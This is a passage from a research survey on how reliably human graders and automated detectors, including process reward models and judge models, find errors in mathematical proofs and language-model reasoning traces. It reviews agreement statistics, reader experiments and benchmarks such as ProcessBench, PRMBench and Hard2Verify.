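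Well-hidden faults could push the judges' error rate well above the published estimate. Suppose that 19.2% of the proofs contain a fault that each judge independently has an even chance of spotting, and that the judges make no other mistakes. They will disagree on half of those proofs, which gives the same 9.6% disagreement as in the corpus. But each judge will be wrong about 9.6% of all the proofs, nearly twice the published estimate, and both will pass the same faulty proof in 4.8% of all cases.

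In Weber's study, seven of the eight mathematicians accepted a proof that deals with the numbers 3*k* + 1 and 3*k* + 2, where 3*k* is a positive multiple of 3. Read literally, the proof leaves out the numbers 1 and 2. This is easy to repair, and perhaps the seven noticed it and didn't care. But Weber does not report that any of them mentioned it, so we can't tell from their agreement whether they forgave the omission or missed it.

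Reviewing the disagreements, as the corpus's coordinator did, cannot uncover mistakes that both judges made. To put an upper limit on the error rate, researchers would need to recheck proofs on which the judges agreed. They could ask a third expert to spend several hours on each proof in a random sample, or plant known errors and count how many the judges catch.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Two studies from 2026 measured agreement between human graders on other kinds of proof. In *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026), three experts graded five models' answers to 11 graduate-level problems in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. All three had long experience grading graduate mathematics and had a reference solution for each problem. They scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and then each expert decided separately which of their own scores should count as correct.

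When the models received only the question, Cohen's kappa for the three pairs of experts averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.77. When the prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step, kappa averaged 0.61 and ranged from 0.48 to 0.83. Each set contained only 55 answers, so a few changed verdicts could account for the difference between the averages. Nader and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to different ideas about where partial credit begins and ends. Each expert chose their own cut-off. The Open Proof Corpus avoided this problem by having every grader pass a proof worth 5 points out of 7.

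Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, studied homework from an undergraduate computer science course that requires proofs. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant independently graded 30 students' answers to one assignment's hardest proof question, which had five parts, using the same marking scheme. They gave the same mark for the quality of the solution in 86.67% of cases and for the quality of the writing in 95.33%. Agreement on the solution ranged from 70% on one part to 100% on another. Disagreements often arose because one assistant had missed an error.

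These studies are hard to rank because raw agreement and kappa can give different impressions. The GTBench experts' average kappa of 0.68 looks much worse than the roughly 0.80 estimated earlier for the Open Proof Corpus, but the raw figures are much closer. The GTBench experts passed about 25% of the answers in the first set. If each expert passed that share, two of them would agree 63% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.68 would correspond to raw agreement of about 88%, compared with 90.4% for the corpus's judges.

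Kappa is lower for GTBench than for the corpus mainly because most GTBench answers were wrong, so graders were more likely to agree by chance. The corpus had a more even mix of correct and incorrect proofs.

Mahinpei and colleagues give raw percentages only, and what these mean depends on how often the assistants gave the same mark to everybody. Suppose, for simplicity, that there were only two possible marks for writing. The same 95.33% agreement could then produce very different values of kappa:

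| Share of answers to which each assistant gives the higher mark | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.74 |
| 97% | 94% | 0.20 |

In the last case, the assistants agree mainly because nearly all the writing is good. They might be poor at recognising bad writing, or there might be too little of it to tell. Raw agreement is the right measure for a student who wants to know whether a second grader would have given the same mark, but a researcher studying whether graders can distinguish good work from bad needs kappa or, better still, the full count of how often each pair of marks occurred.

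### Everyday inference

The studies so far concern mathematics, where graders have similar training and a strict idea of what it means for one statement to follow from another. In other fields, people also disagree about what follows from what. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied judgements about whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement often persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context the raters saw, and they concluded that much of it was not just noise.

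Readers may disagree about whether it follows from "The chairman lost the vote and resigned" that he resigned because he lost. Many would say it does, because that is what a writer would normally mean. A stricter reader would say it doesn't, because he might have planned to leave anyway. If people disagreed only because some had read carelessly, asking more of them would show that most give the same answer and a few make mistakes. But if they have different ideas about what "follows" means, asking more people only measures the split more precisely.

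Models also reason about medicine, law and office politics, where many steps resemble the sentence about the chairman more than a line of algebra. We therefore can't infer much from the 90.4% agreement on competition proofs about how well graders would agree on such steps.

### Three causes of disagreement and what helps

Two graders may disagree because one missed an error, because they apply different standards, or because they read the text differently, and each cause needs a different remedy.

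Extra time helps most with missed errors. Three of Weber's eight mathematicians could not decide whether one published proof was valid, and a fourth called it "probably valid" but wanted more time to confirm this. Discussion should also work well, because an expert can usually recognise a definite mistake once somebody points it out. A marking scheme helps much less. The teaching assistants had one and still missed errors, as did the judges of the Open Proof Corpus, but it can remind graders to look for common faults, such as a missing case.

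When graders disagree because their standards differ, more time does little to help. Weber's mathematicians had all seen the gap in the argument about *n*² and would not have learned anything from studying it longer. Discussion may not help much either, since most of the mathematicians who had accepted the calculus argument kept their verdict after reading an objection. The best remedy for this kind of disagreement is a marking scheme, particularly if graders try it out first and report the cases it does not cover. But two teams with different schemes could each have excellent agreement among their own graders and still give the same proof different grades.

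Disagreements that come from different readings of the text are the hardest to identify from published results. The proof about 3*k* + 1 and 3*k* + 2 omits the statement that *n* must be one of these numbers. Seven mathematicians accepted it anyway, and the eighth rejected it because its opening lines were awkwardly presented. He may have read those lines differently, or he may have understood them and wanted better writing. Discussion can reveal that two graders are talking about different claims. A marking scheme can include a rule for ambiguous sentences, such as accepting any reading that makes the argument work, but graders cannot use it to find out what the writer meant.

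Researchers could learn more about why graders disagree by showing each grader the other's reasons and recording the response, as Inglis and colleagues did with the people who had accepted their calculus argument. A grader who had missed an error would probably change the verdict. One with a different standard would probably accept that the gap exists but deny that it matters. One who had read the text differently would say that the other grader is objecting to something the argument never claimed.

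## Reader experiments: what people read into a model's reasoning

People usually read more into an argument than its author wrote. They can add two different things to a model's reasoning trace. One is a missing premise that repairs the argument, such as "*x* is a length" in the step from *x*² = 4 to *x* = 2. The other is a story about what the model was doing or intending, such as that it got stuck, had a doubt, or noticed its own mistake.

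A grader can often defend a premise by pointing to the problem, but a story about what the model was thinking is much harder to defend. If a trace contains "wait, that's wrong" followed by a new calculation, a grader can check the calculation, but the text doesn't show whether the model detected an error.

### The "aha moment"

The best-known example comes from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that shows its full traces. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) quotes one of its lines: "Wait, that's an aha moment I can flag here". According to *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's own paper presented the "aha moment" as one of the model's most impressive behaviours, as if the model had suddenly realised something.

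Kambhampati and colleagues think it is unwarranted to read a model's "aha" as a sign of sudden insight. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in her mind. They argue that a language model has no internal state of the human kind that could suddenly change. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and repeats its computation on the longer text to get the next one. The computation after "aha" differs from the one before it only because the text is one token longer. The researchers suggest that models may write such phrases because they imitate the human writing they learned from.

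They are right that the phrase alone doesn't show that the model's state changed, but it may have changed anyway. The model does a lot of internal computation before each token, and some of it might detect that an earlier line was wrong. The extra token can also matter, because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. Researchers can test what such a phrase does by deleting it and seeing what the model writes instead.

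### Which sentence caused which?

Levy and colleagues used deletion to test how well people understand reasoning traces. They had R1 and Qwen3-32B each write a trace for 15 school arithmetic problems. They picked a target sentence in a trace, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the target again. The models ran without randomness, so only the deletion could change the result.

Another language model then rated how similar the old and new targets were, from 0 to 10. A rating of 2 or less meant that the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or more meant that it didn't. Levy and colleagues left out the cases in between. They checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found all the ratings accurate.

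Eighty native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree then each answered 50 questions. Every question showed a trace up to the target and marked four earlier sentences. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted, and the readers had to identify it. As a hint, they saw how the changed target began.

Readers chose the correct sentence 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best reader got 48% and the worst 12%. Neither a background in science or technology nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On half of the questions, at least half of the readers chose the same sentence, but 40% of those choices were right.

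The readers got 37.8% right on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. Eighty people guessing would be unlikely to score that far below chance, so something in Qwen's traces must have drawn readers to the wrong sentences.

In one of the paper's examples, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model starts its next one with "So first, maybe I should find". An obvious choice is the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but deleting it doesn't change the target, presumably because the model can still find the length in the problem.

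A reader can fail this test and still understand the trace quite well. If two places in the text supply the same number, deleting either may change nothing, even if the model uses both. The test also counts a change of method as a change. In another question, a deletion turned "16 divided by 4 is 4" into a line that starts calculating 25% of 16 with the decimal 0.25, which is an equivalent calculation.

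The test measures whether people understand causal dependence, not whether they can judge logical validity. The statement "Each sprint is 60 meters" follows from the problem regardless of what caused the model to write it. A grader could therefore get all 50 questions wrong and still grade every line of arithmetic correctly.

Valmeekam and colleagues complain that manual evaluation requires reading intent into a model's text. The experiment supports this complaint about graders who claim to know why the model wrote a line, but not about graders who ask only whether the line follows. It also suggests that phrases like "Hmm" are more than decoration. Deleting one changed what the model wrote next, although this doesn't show that the phrase reported a thought.

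### Do traces make people believe wrong answers?

Many chatbot users can't check an answer and have to decide whether to believe it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested how different explanations affect that decision. Palod and Kambhampati also helped write *Beyond Semantics*, which contains the complaint about intent.

High-school graduates each received eight hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with R1's answers, four of which were right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

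Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. Each of the others also saw one of the following: R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer. Another model wrote the explanations and the two-sided arguments after R1 had answered.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of wrong answers among the answers readers accept. Half of the answers were wrong, so a reader who accepted all of them would have a false trust of 50%.

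| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

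In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers who saw the full trace accepted many more of the right answers than readers who saw only the answer, and no more of the wrong ones. The answer-only group had the highest false trust. The researchers attribute this to the readers' limited knowledge, which left them little basis for judging an answer on its own. They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures don't support this for traces.

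The table shows that only the one-sided explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 58.0%. Traces and summaries did not, though Kambhampati and colleagues cite this experiment as showing that people are more likely to accept wrong answers when they see a trace or a summary than when they see the answer alone.

The arguments for and against gave the lowest false trust and tied with the full trace for the most correct judgements. This result is promising but weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2% and 46.9% could easily be chance. Palod and colleagues also say that only the arguments for and against helped people both accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but the summaries did both too, by a smaller amount.

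False trust also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that R1 had been right nine times out of ten and that readers of the full trace had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Their false trust would then have been

(0.1 × 54.0) / (0.1 × 54.0 + 0.9 × 75.0) ≈ 7%.

The figures above 40% therefore don't tell us how often people go wrong when they use a chatbot for problems it can usually solve.

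The experiment gives better evidence about what readers read into a model's reasoning. After each problem, they said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full traces. Yet a different model wrote the one-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so they couldn't be a record of how R1 reached its answer.

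Readers' feeling of understanding was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

### Planted errors and confident wording

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked people to judge the reasoning itself rather than the answer. In each moral scenario, which had a picture and a short text, a model judged whether something was acceptable. The researchers started with explanations that two annotators had checked for errors. They left some unchanged and planted an error in the others by removing an important step, adding a contradiction, or inventing a detail. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

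69.0% of readers noticed the contradictions and 66.3% noticed the invented details, but only 39.4% noticed the omissions. Because 15.5% also reported an error in explanations that had none, removing a step raised the share of readers who reported an error by just 24 percentage points.

Some of the readers who missed an omission may have been reading charitably. Park and colleagues point out that people may assume a missing step was too obvious to mention, and accept the argument without asking whether the unstated premise is justified. Such a reader might have been careless or might have understood the argument, but the experiment's scoring can't distinguish the two because every missed omission counts as a failure.

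The same problem affects their finding that omissions are the most common fault in real explanations. They had GPT-5.2 classify explanations from six models, and it found omissions in roughly 56–68% of them. All informal arguments leave something out, so this figure depends heavily on which omissions GPT-5.2 counts as faults.

Readers who missed a planted error trusted the model about as much as those who had read an explanation without errors. Park and colleagues found that readers both missed the error and gave a high rating for agreement or trust in 27.5% of cases with an omission, 14.5% with a contradiction and 13.0% with an invented detail. The rate was about twice as high for omissions mainly because readers missed them more often. Among readers who missed the error, about 45% gave a high rating when the error was an omission and 47% when it was a contradiction.

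The researchers also varied the wording, using phrases such as "without doubt" in some explanations and "might" and "perhaps" in others. Readers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model hardly changed. These percentages appear to include the error-free explanations, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as hiding some errors. But the effect was strongest for omissions, which readers already missed most often.

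### Belief bias

People who agreed with the model's verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning (the correlation was −0.29). Park and colleagues say their results do not show that agreement reduces attention. Finding an error could just as well have made people agree less, especially since they were asked about errors before they were asked about agreement.

An older experiment gives clearer evidence that a conclusion affects how people judge the reasoning, because the researchers chose which conclusions were believable. In 1983, the psychologists Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The readers were supposed to ignore whether the conclusion was true. These are the commonly cited rates at which they accepted the arguments:

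| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

This tendency is called belief bias. An example of an invalid but believable argument is "No dogs are reptiles, and some pets are reptiles, so some dogs are not pets." The conclusion is true because some dogs are strays, but it doesn't follow from the premises, which would still hold if every dog were a pet.

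The readers accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, whether or not they believed the conclusion. But they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. A believable conclusion raised acceptance by 61 percentage points for invalid arguments and by 33 for valid ones.

Graders who have the answer key find a correct final answer believable, so belief bias would make them most lenient towards bad reasoning that happens to reach it. For example, someone who already knows that 16/64 is 1/4 has less reason to look closely at a solution that gets there by crossing out the 6s.

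### Clear traces and easy questions

Researchers sometimes ask people how clear a trace is instead of testing what they understood. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) did this in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, a study of which traces make good training material. They showed 100 people questions about who somebody worked for during a certain period, with the answer and a trace. Each group of 25 saw one kind of trace: R1's own, a summary of it, an explanation of it written afterwards, or a short trace the researchers built by rule. The rule-built traces were always correct, and each named the relation between the two periods and quoted the relevant fact.

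The readers found R1's traces the hardest to follow. On a scale of 1 to 5, they scored 3.46 for "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion", compared with 4.28 for the explanations, 4.54 for the summaries and 4.84 for the rule-built traces. R1's traces scored 4.65 for mental demand, compared with 2.31 for the rule-built ones.

These ratings show how clear readers found the traces, but not whether the traces were correct. Bhambri and colleagues also built false traces for training models, which had the same form as the correct ones but used the wrong relation and the wrong fact. They didn't show these to the readers. A false trace would probably seem just as easy to follow, and a reader would discover the mistake only by checking the dates. The high score for having "no major gaps" (4.72) also reflects only the readers' impression, because nobody had planted any gaps for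 them to find.

People may also confuse clarity with correctness when a study asks about both. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated models' answers, not their reasoning traces, on several criteria. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

Readers can do well under easier conditions. For *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) designed two interactive displays of R1's traces and compared them with the plain text. Their 18 participants had no time limit, and each worked through three traces, which dealt with a simple sum, a question about dates in a short passage, and a logic puzzle with four houses. With the plain text, 17 of the 18 correctly judged whether the final answer was right, compared with 17 for one display and 16 for the other.

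Felder and colleagues attribute this to the questions, which were easy and had answers people could check themselves. For example, a reader can work out how many years passed between June 1410 and 1422 without the trace. The result shows that a long trace doesn't stop people from recognising a correct answer they can verify, but the study didn't test whether they can tell if the steps are valid.

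The same readers had more trouble describing the trace. When they read the plain text, they typically misjudged how much of it was checking by about 15 percentage points. Only 11 of the 18 identified the step at which the model "became confident". There is a correct step to identify only if phrases such as "I'm confident this is correct" mark a real change in the model, an assumption that Kambhampati and colleagues reject for "aha".

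### Would experts do better?

Most of these readers lacked an expert grader's knowledge, time or marking scheme. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who would struggle to solve the problems. Park and colleagues asked one quick question about moral judgements that may have no agreed answer. The readers' error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a mathematician with an hour and a marking scheme would pass a faulty proof. The repeated gradings in the Open Proof Corpus are better evidence.

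The deletion test might well be just as hard for experts, since knowing mathematics isn't enough to work out what a model would have written without the word "Hmm". But an expert marking validity rarely needs to know this, and a marking scheme can remove some of the remaining guesswork, as the Open Proof Corpus's rule on supposedly trivial steps did.

Belief bias is more likely to affect experts, because they often know that a statement is true before they read the proof. We can't tell from the studies of lay readers how strong this effect is in people trained to look for gaps. Researchers could measure it by putting the same faulty step into proofs of true and false statements and comparing how often experts catch it in each.

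A marking scheme that lists omissions as a type of error would probably help graders find more of them. When Park and colleagues gave an automated grader a list of error types instead of a general question, the share of omissions it found rose from 31% to 79%, and its false alarm rate stayed at 20%. When they told it to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% of them but also reported errors in half of the clean explanations. Human graders given the same instruction might also start to fail arguments for leaving out things that everybody knows.

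## Benchmark tests of automated step-by-step error detectors

Automated graders can check far more reasoning than people can, but their error rates have to be measured. Researchers have done this mostly for mathematics. They run a process reward model or a model judge on solutions in which people have already marked the errors, then count how many of those errors it finds and how many sound steps it flags.

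### Where step labels come from

Systematic errors in a process reward model's step labels can carry over into its scores. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, the best-known set of human labels, in which people marked the steps of model-written solutions to competition problems. Alibaba's Qwen team notes in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) that human labels are high-quality but expensive.

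Math-Shepherd used the cheaper method for its process reward model, scoring each step by its chance of success. It gave a model the solution up to that step, had the model finish it several times, and took the share of completions that reached the correct answer as the score.

Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20 and writes "There are 19 numbers to add," when there are 20. The model then finishes the solution eight times. Seven completions use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 with *n* = 20 and get the right answer, 210. The other multiplies 19 by the average, 10.5, and gets 199.5. The wrong step scores 7/8, or 0.875, because seven of the eight completions reach the right answer.

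Suppose the same model must count the ways to cover a chessboard with dominoes. It writes, "The board has 64 squares, so we need 32 dominoes." This step is correct, but it scores 0.125 because the problem is hard and only one of eight completions reaches the right answer, 12,988,816.

A researcher who counts steps scoring 0.5 or more as correct will mislabel both the domino step and the miscount. Accepting every step with at least one successful completion will fix the label on the domino step, but the miscount will still be marked correct.

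Eight completions also give a noisy estimate. If the model has a 20% chance of success from some step, all eight completions will fail 17% of the time (0.8⁸). More completions would reduce this noise, but they wouldn't fix the two labels above, because the scores measure a step's utility, not its validity.

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) raise two objections to such labels. First, the labels depend on the model that writes the completions. A stronger model would solve the domino problem more often, so the same sentence would get a higher score. Second, models often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Among solutions with correct final answers, experts found errors in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. On hard problems, a successful completion is therefore weak evidence that the steps before it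 were sound.

Another model can also supply the labels. The Qwen team combined sampled completions with the verdicts of a model judge, and *R-PRM* (2025) says this reduced the noise. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a detector on a language model's own judgements, without human step labels. This saves money, but the detector may learn to miss the same errors as the language model.

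Researchers are still trying to improve step labels based on the final answer. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) favours steps that move the model towards the correct answer, and reports better error detection than with labels from sampled completions. These labels still measure how useful a step is, not whether it is correct, so a correct step that brings the answer no closer could score badly.

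### From sorting words to olympiad proofs

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test called BIG-Bench Mistake. It contains 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and multistep arithmetic. In one trace, the model had to sort four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" in its fourth step.

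Tyen and colleagues found that people without special training easily spotted errors in the reasoning traces and agreed almost perfectly about where they were. Language models did much worse. The best, GPT-4, correctly identified the first wrong step, or reported correctly that there was none, in 52.87% of the traces. Models could usually correct an error when they were told where it was.

ProcessBench followed in December 2024 with harder problems. It contains 3,400 solutions, written by 12 open models, to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to olympiad questions. A detector must again find the first error or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a detector that passes every solution scores 0. Zheng and colleagues call this score F1, but it differs from the usual F1, so later researchers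 renamed it balanced F1.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model trained to reason at length, scored 87.9 when prompted as a judge. GPT-4o scored 61.9, and the best process reward model then available scored 42.1. Zheng and colleagues also trained a process reward model on the human labels in PRM800K. It scored 56.5, compared with 31.5 for Math-Shepherd. They take this as evidence that training on human labels produces better detectors, but the two detectors were built on different language models, which could explain part of the gap.

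*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests which kinds of errors automated detectors miss. The researchers had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K, producing 6,216 test cases and 83,456 step labels in nine categories. People scored 83.8 on the benchmark's own scale, and the best models scored 68.8. Many detectors were far too lenient. ReasonEval-7B, a process reward model, accepted 95.5% of the correct steps but flagged only 21.2% of the wrong ones.

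Part of the gap between models and people comes from what Song and colleagues count as an error. Two of their categories cover redundant and circular steps, though they say redundancy does not affect correctness. A detector built to judge validity therefore loses points for accepting a true but unnecessary step. The Qwen team's largest process reward model scored 54.6 on these two categories and 73.9 on those that test soundness.

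In January 2025, the Qwen team's detector was close to the best general models on PRMBench, and it scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. But it did badly on the harder material in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark has 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, selected from those that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems have no short answer to check. A step passes only if it is correct and sufficiently justified, and any step that relies on an earlier mistake fails.

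| Detector | ProcessBench, first error | PRMBench | Hard2Verify, first error | Hard2Verify, every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | – | 69.7 | 85.8 |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 68.8 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 66.8 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0 | – | 2.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 68.2 | 37.3 | 35.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 8.4 | 34.1 |

The ProcessBench and Hard2Verify scores are balanced F1, while PRMBench uses its own formula.

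The Qwen detector's score of 37.3 is poor on this material but much better than guessing. Pandit and colleagues say it is well below random guessing, which they put at 50, but that baseline is fair only for deciding whether a single step is right, not for finding the first error. With about nine steps per solution, a guesser that reports "no error" half the time and otherwise picks a step at random would correctly judge about half of the faultless solutions and only 5% of the faulty ones, for a balanced F1 of about 10.

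### Where detection stands

GPT-5 scored 85.8 for judging every step, but it was not equally accurate on correct and wrong steps. Pandit and colleagues also report the ordinary average of the two accuracies, 86.5, and only one pair fits both figures, about 94% and 79%. Since the detectors they tested generally erred on the side of passing steps, GPT-5 probably passed 94% of the correct steps and caught 79% of the wrong ones. This is good performance on olympiad proofs, but about one wrong step in five was still passed as correct.

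Weaker models accepted almost everything as correct. Even Seed-OSS-36B, a relatively strong open model, accepted a solution's claim about all inputs when the solution had proved it for only one. Giving a model more room to reason helped, with the balanced F1 of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B rising from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, majority voting over many quick attempts made almost no difference, which suggests that the attempts tended to miss the same errors.

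Pandit and colleagues also conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving, which they see as some reason for optimism about future graders. When the three models that wrote the solutions graded their own work, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. However, a detector that marked every step correct would judge exactly as many steps correctly as the model had written correctly, so the result shows only that the models usually did better than such a detector.

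These scores are a year old, and developers have since released stronger models. Specialised detectors seem to have improved more slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares detectors on ProcessBench, and the Qwen team's 2025 series still had the best overall result. A detector trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

Most of this evidence concerns mathematics. One exception is MR-Ben, which also covers logic, physics, chemistry, medicine, biology and code, according to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models.

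### How good are the benchmarks' labels?

Errors in the labels limit how well a detector can score. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and required them to pass an examination first. The annotators still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions.

Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth joined until three gave the same verdict. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which no three annotators agreed, about 30% of the total, and kept 3,400.

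When no three of the five annotators agreed about a solution, they must have given at least three different verdicts, because if they had given only two, at least three of them would have agreed. For example, two might have put the first error in step 3, two in step 4, and one might have found no error. Many of these experts may have agreed that the solution contained an error but disagreed about where the first one was.

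The remaining solutions were easier to label than the discarded ones, and are probably easier for detectors to judge too. A detector that judges 88% of the remaining solutions correctly could be correct on anywhere from 62% to 92% of the original set, depending on its accuracy on the discarded ones, some of which may have no correct verdict.

Some of the labels are also disputed. Among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions in the benchmark, 26.6% needed all five annotators, so two of the five disagreed with the final label. A detector whose answer matches theirs loses points. Among error-free grade-school solutions, 0.5% needed all five, so the labels are least certain for the hardest problems.

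VisualProcessBench, which tests reasoning about images, also leaves out doubtful steps. Its 26,950 human labels mark steps as correct, incorrect or neutral, and *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) explains that researchers leave the neutral steps out of the scores. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but a grader in practice can't skip a step just because people would find it hard to classify.

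For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues gave annotators the official solutions and had reviewers check each annotation three times. They also excluded solutions with only a few long, dense steps, which are hard to mark step by step.

Researchers know where planted errors are, so PRMBench's labels depend less on whether an annotator can find a subtle mistake. But they do depend on whether GPT-4o made the change it was told to make. Song and colleagues had five volunteers check 10% of the cases, and the volunteers found over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. In the remaining cases, less than 8% of those checked, the supposed error may not be an error.

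Pandit and colleagues object that planted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. When a model makes a mistake, the rest of its solution usually builds on it. Changing one line of a correct solution may leave a visible mismatch with the next line or introduce a mistake no model would have made.

The scores give this worry some support. o1-mini beat GPT-4o by 26 points on ProcessBench, which uses natural errors, but by only 2 on PRMBench, which uses planted ones. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, and Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 cases, so the planted errors may not be the main reason for the difference. Whatever the reason, a researcher's choice between the two models could depend on which benchmark they consulted.

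### Errors that the model abandons

ProcessBench and BIG-Bench Mistake label only the first error in a solution, because it is hard to define correctness for the steps after it. If a solution wrongly concludes that *x* = 2 and then that 3*x* = 6, the second step follows from the first but may still be false. Researchers handle such steps by convention. Hard2Verify's annotators mark them wrong, and *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* treats every step after ProcessBench's first error as incorrect.

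Finding the first error is enough to judge a short solution that goes wrong and never recovers. In a long trace, the model may later correct that error or abandon the method that contained it, so finding the error doesn't show whether the final argument is sound.

In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how often errors in a reasoning trace contribute to the final answer. They split each trace into small pieces, usually sentences, and linked each piece to the later pieces that use it. They could then follow the links from an error to see whether it contributed.

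They applied this to traces that QwQ-32B, another of the Qwen team's models, wrote for 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of the 123 erroneous steps, 98 were never used for the answer, 12 were on the path to an answer that was still correct, and 13 led to a wrong answer. There were about four errors per trace, so a detector that found the first one would usually flag a step the model had abandoned.

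The share of unused errors varied a lot. It was 89% for DeepSeek-R1 on the same problems and 64% for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Lee and colleagues say that models not trained to write long traces had low rates on AIME. That is true of Qwen2.5-32B, at 34%, but they report 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

This analysis itself relies on models. Two of Google's Gemini 3 models drew the links and classified the pieces, and one of them decided which steps were wrong. Lee and colleagues checked this in several ways:

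- Two people independently annotated each of 31 traces and agreed closely on the links, so the task has fairly clear answers. The best model matched the human links less well, with an F1 of 0.65.
- People reviewed 153 steps that the model had marked as errors. They judged 61% to be real errors, 19% to be somewhat wrong and 20% not to be errors.
- The authors inspected 30 of the supposedly unused errors. In 10% of cases the model had missed a link, and the rest really were unused.
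- When they repeated the annotation of DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces with GPT-5.1, the unused share was 89.7% instead of 89.3%.

If 10% of the 98 QwQ-32B errors counted as unused were in fact used, the count would fall to 88 of 123, or 72%, which is still a clear majority. Errors the judge missed are a bigger source of uncertainty, because Lee and colleagues checked only the ones it flagged. If the judge tended to miss subtle mistakes in the main argument, the true share of unused errors would be lower.

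The checks also support the finer distinctions less strongly. When GPT-5.1 was the annotator, the share of DeepSeek-R1's errors that led to a wrong answer fell from 7.0% to 1.1%.

Existing process reward models perform poorly on reasoning traces that include planning and self-checking. Lee and colleagues report that 24–51% of the errors flagged by such models, including the Qwen team's, were in passages that only stated a plan or commented on earlier work. A passage such as "Let me double-check" can't be mathematically wrong. The Qwen models can also process only 4,096 tokens at a time, and many traces are longer.

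A better detector would record whether the model later corrected, abandoned or used each error. *GPRM* (2026) comes closer to this by judging a step partly on whether later steps use it reasonably. This requires the rest of the trace, so the detector can't score a step as soon as the model has written it. The label also no longer measures validity alone.

### False alarms add up

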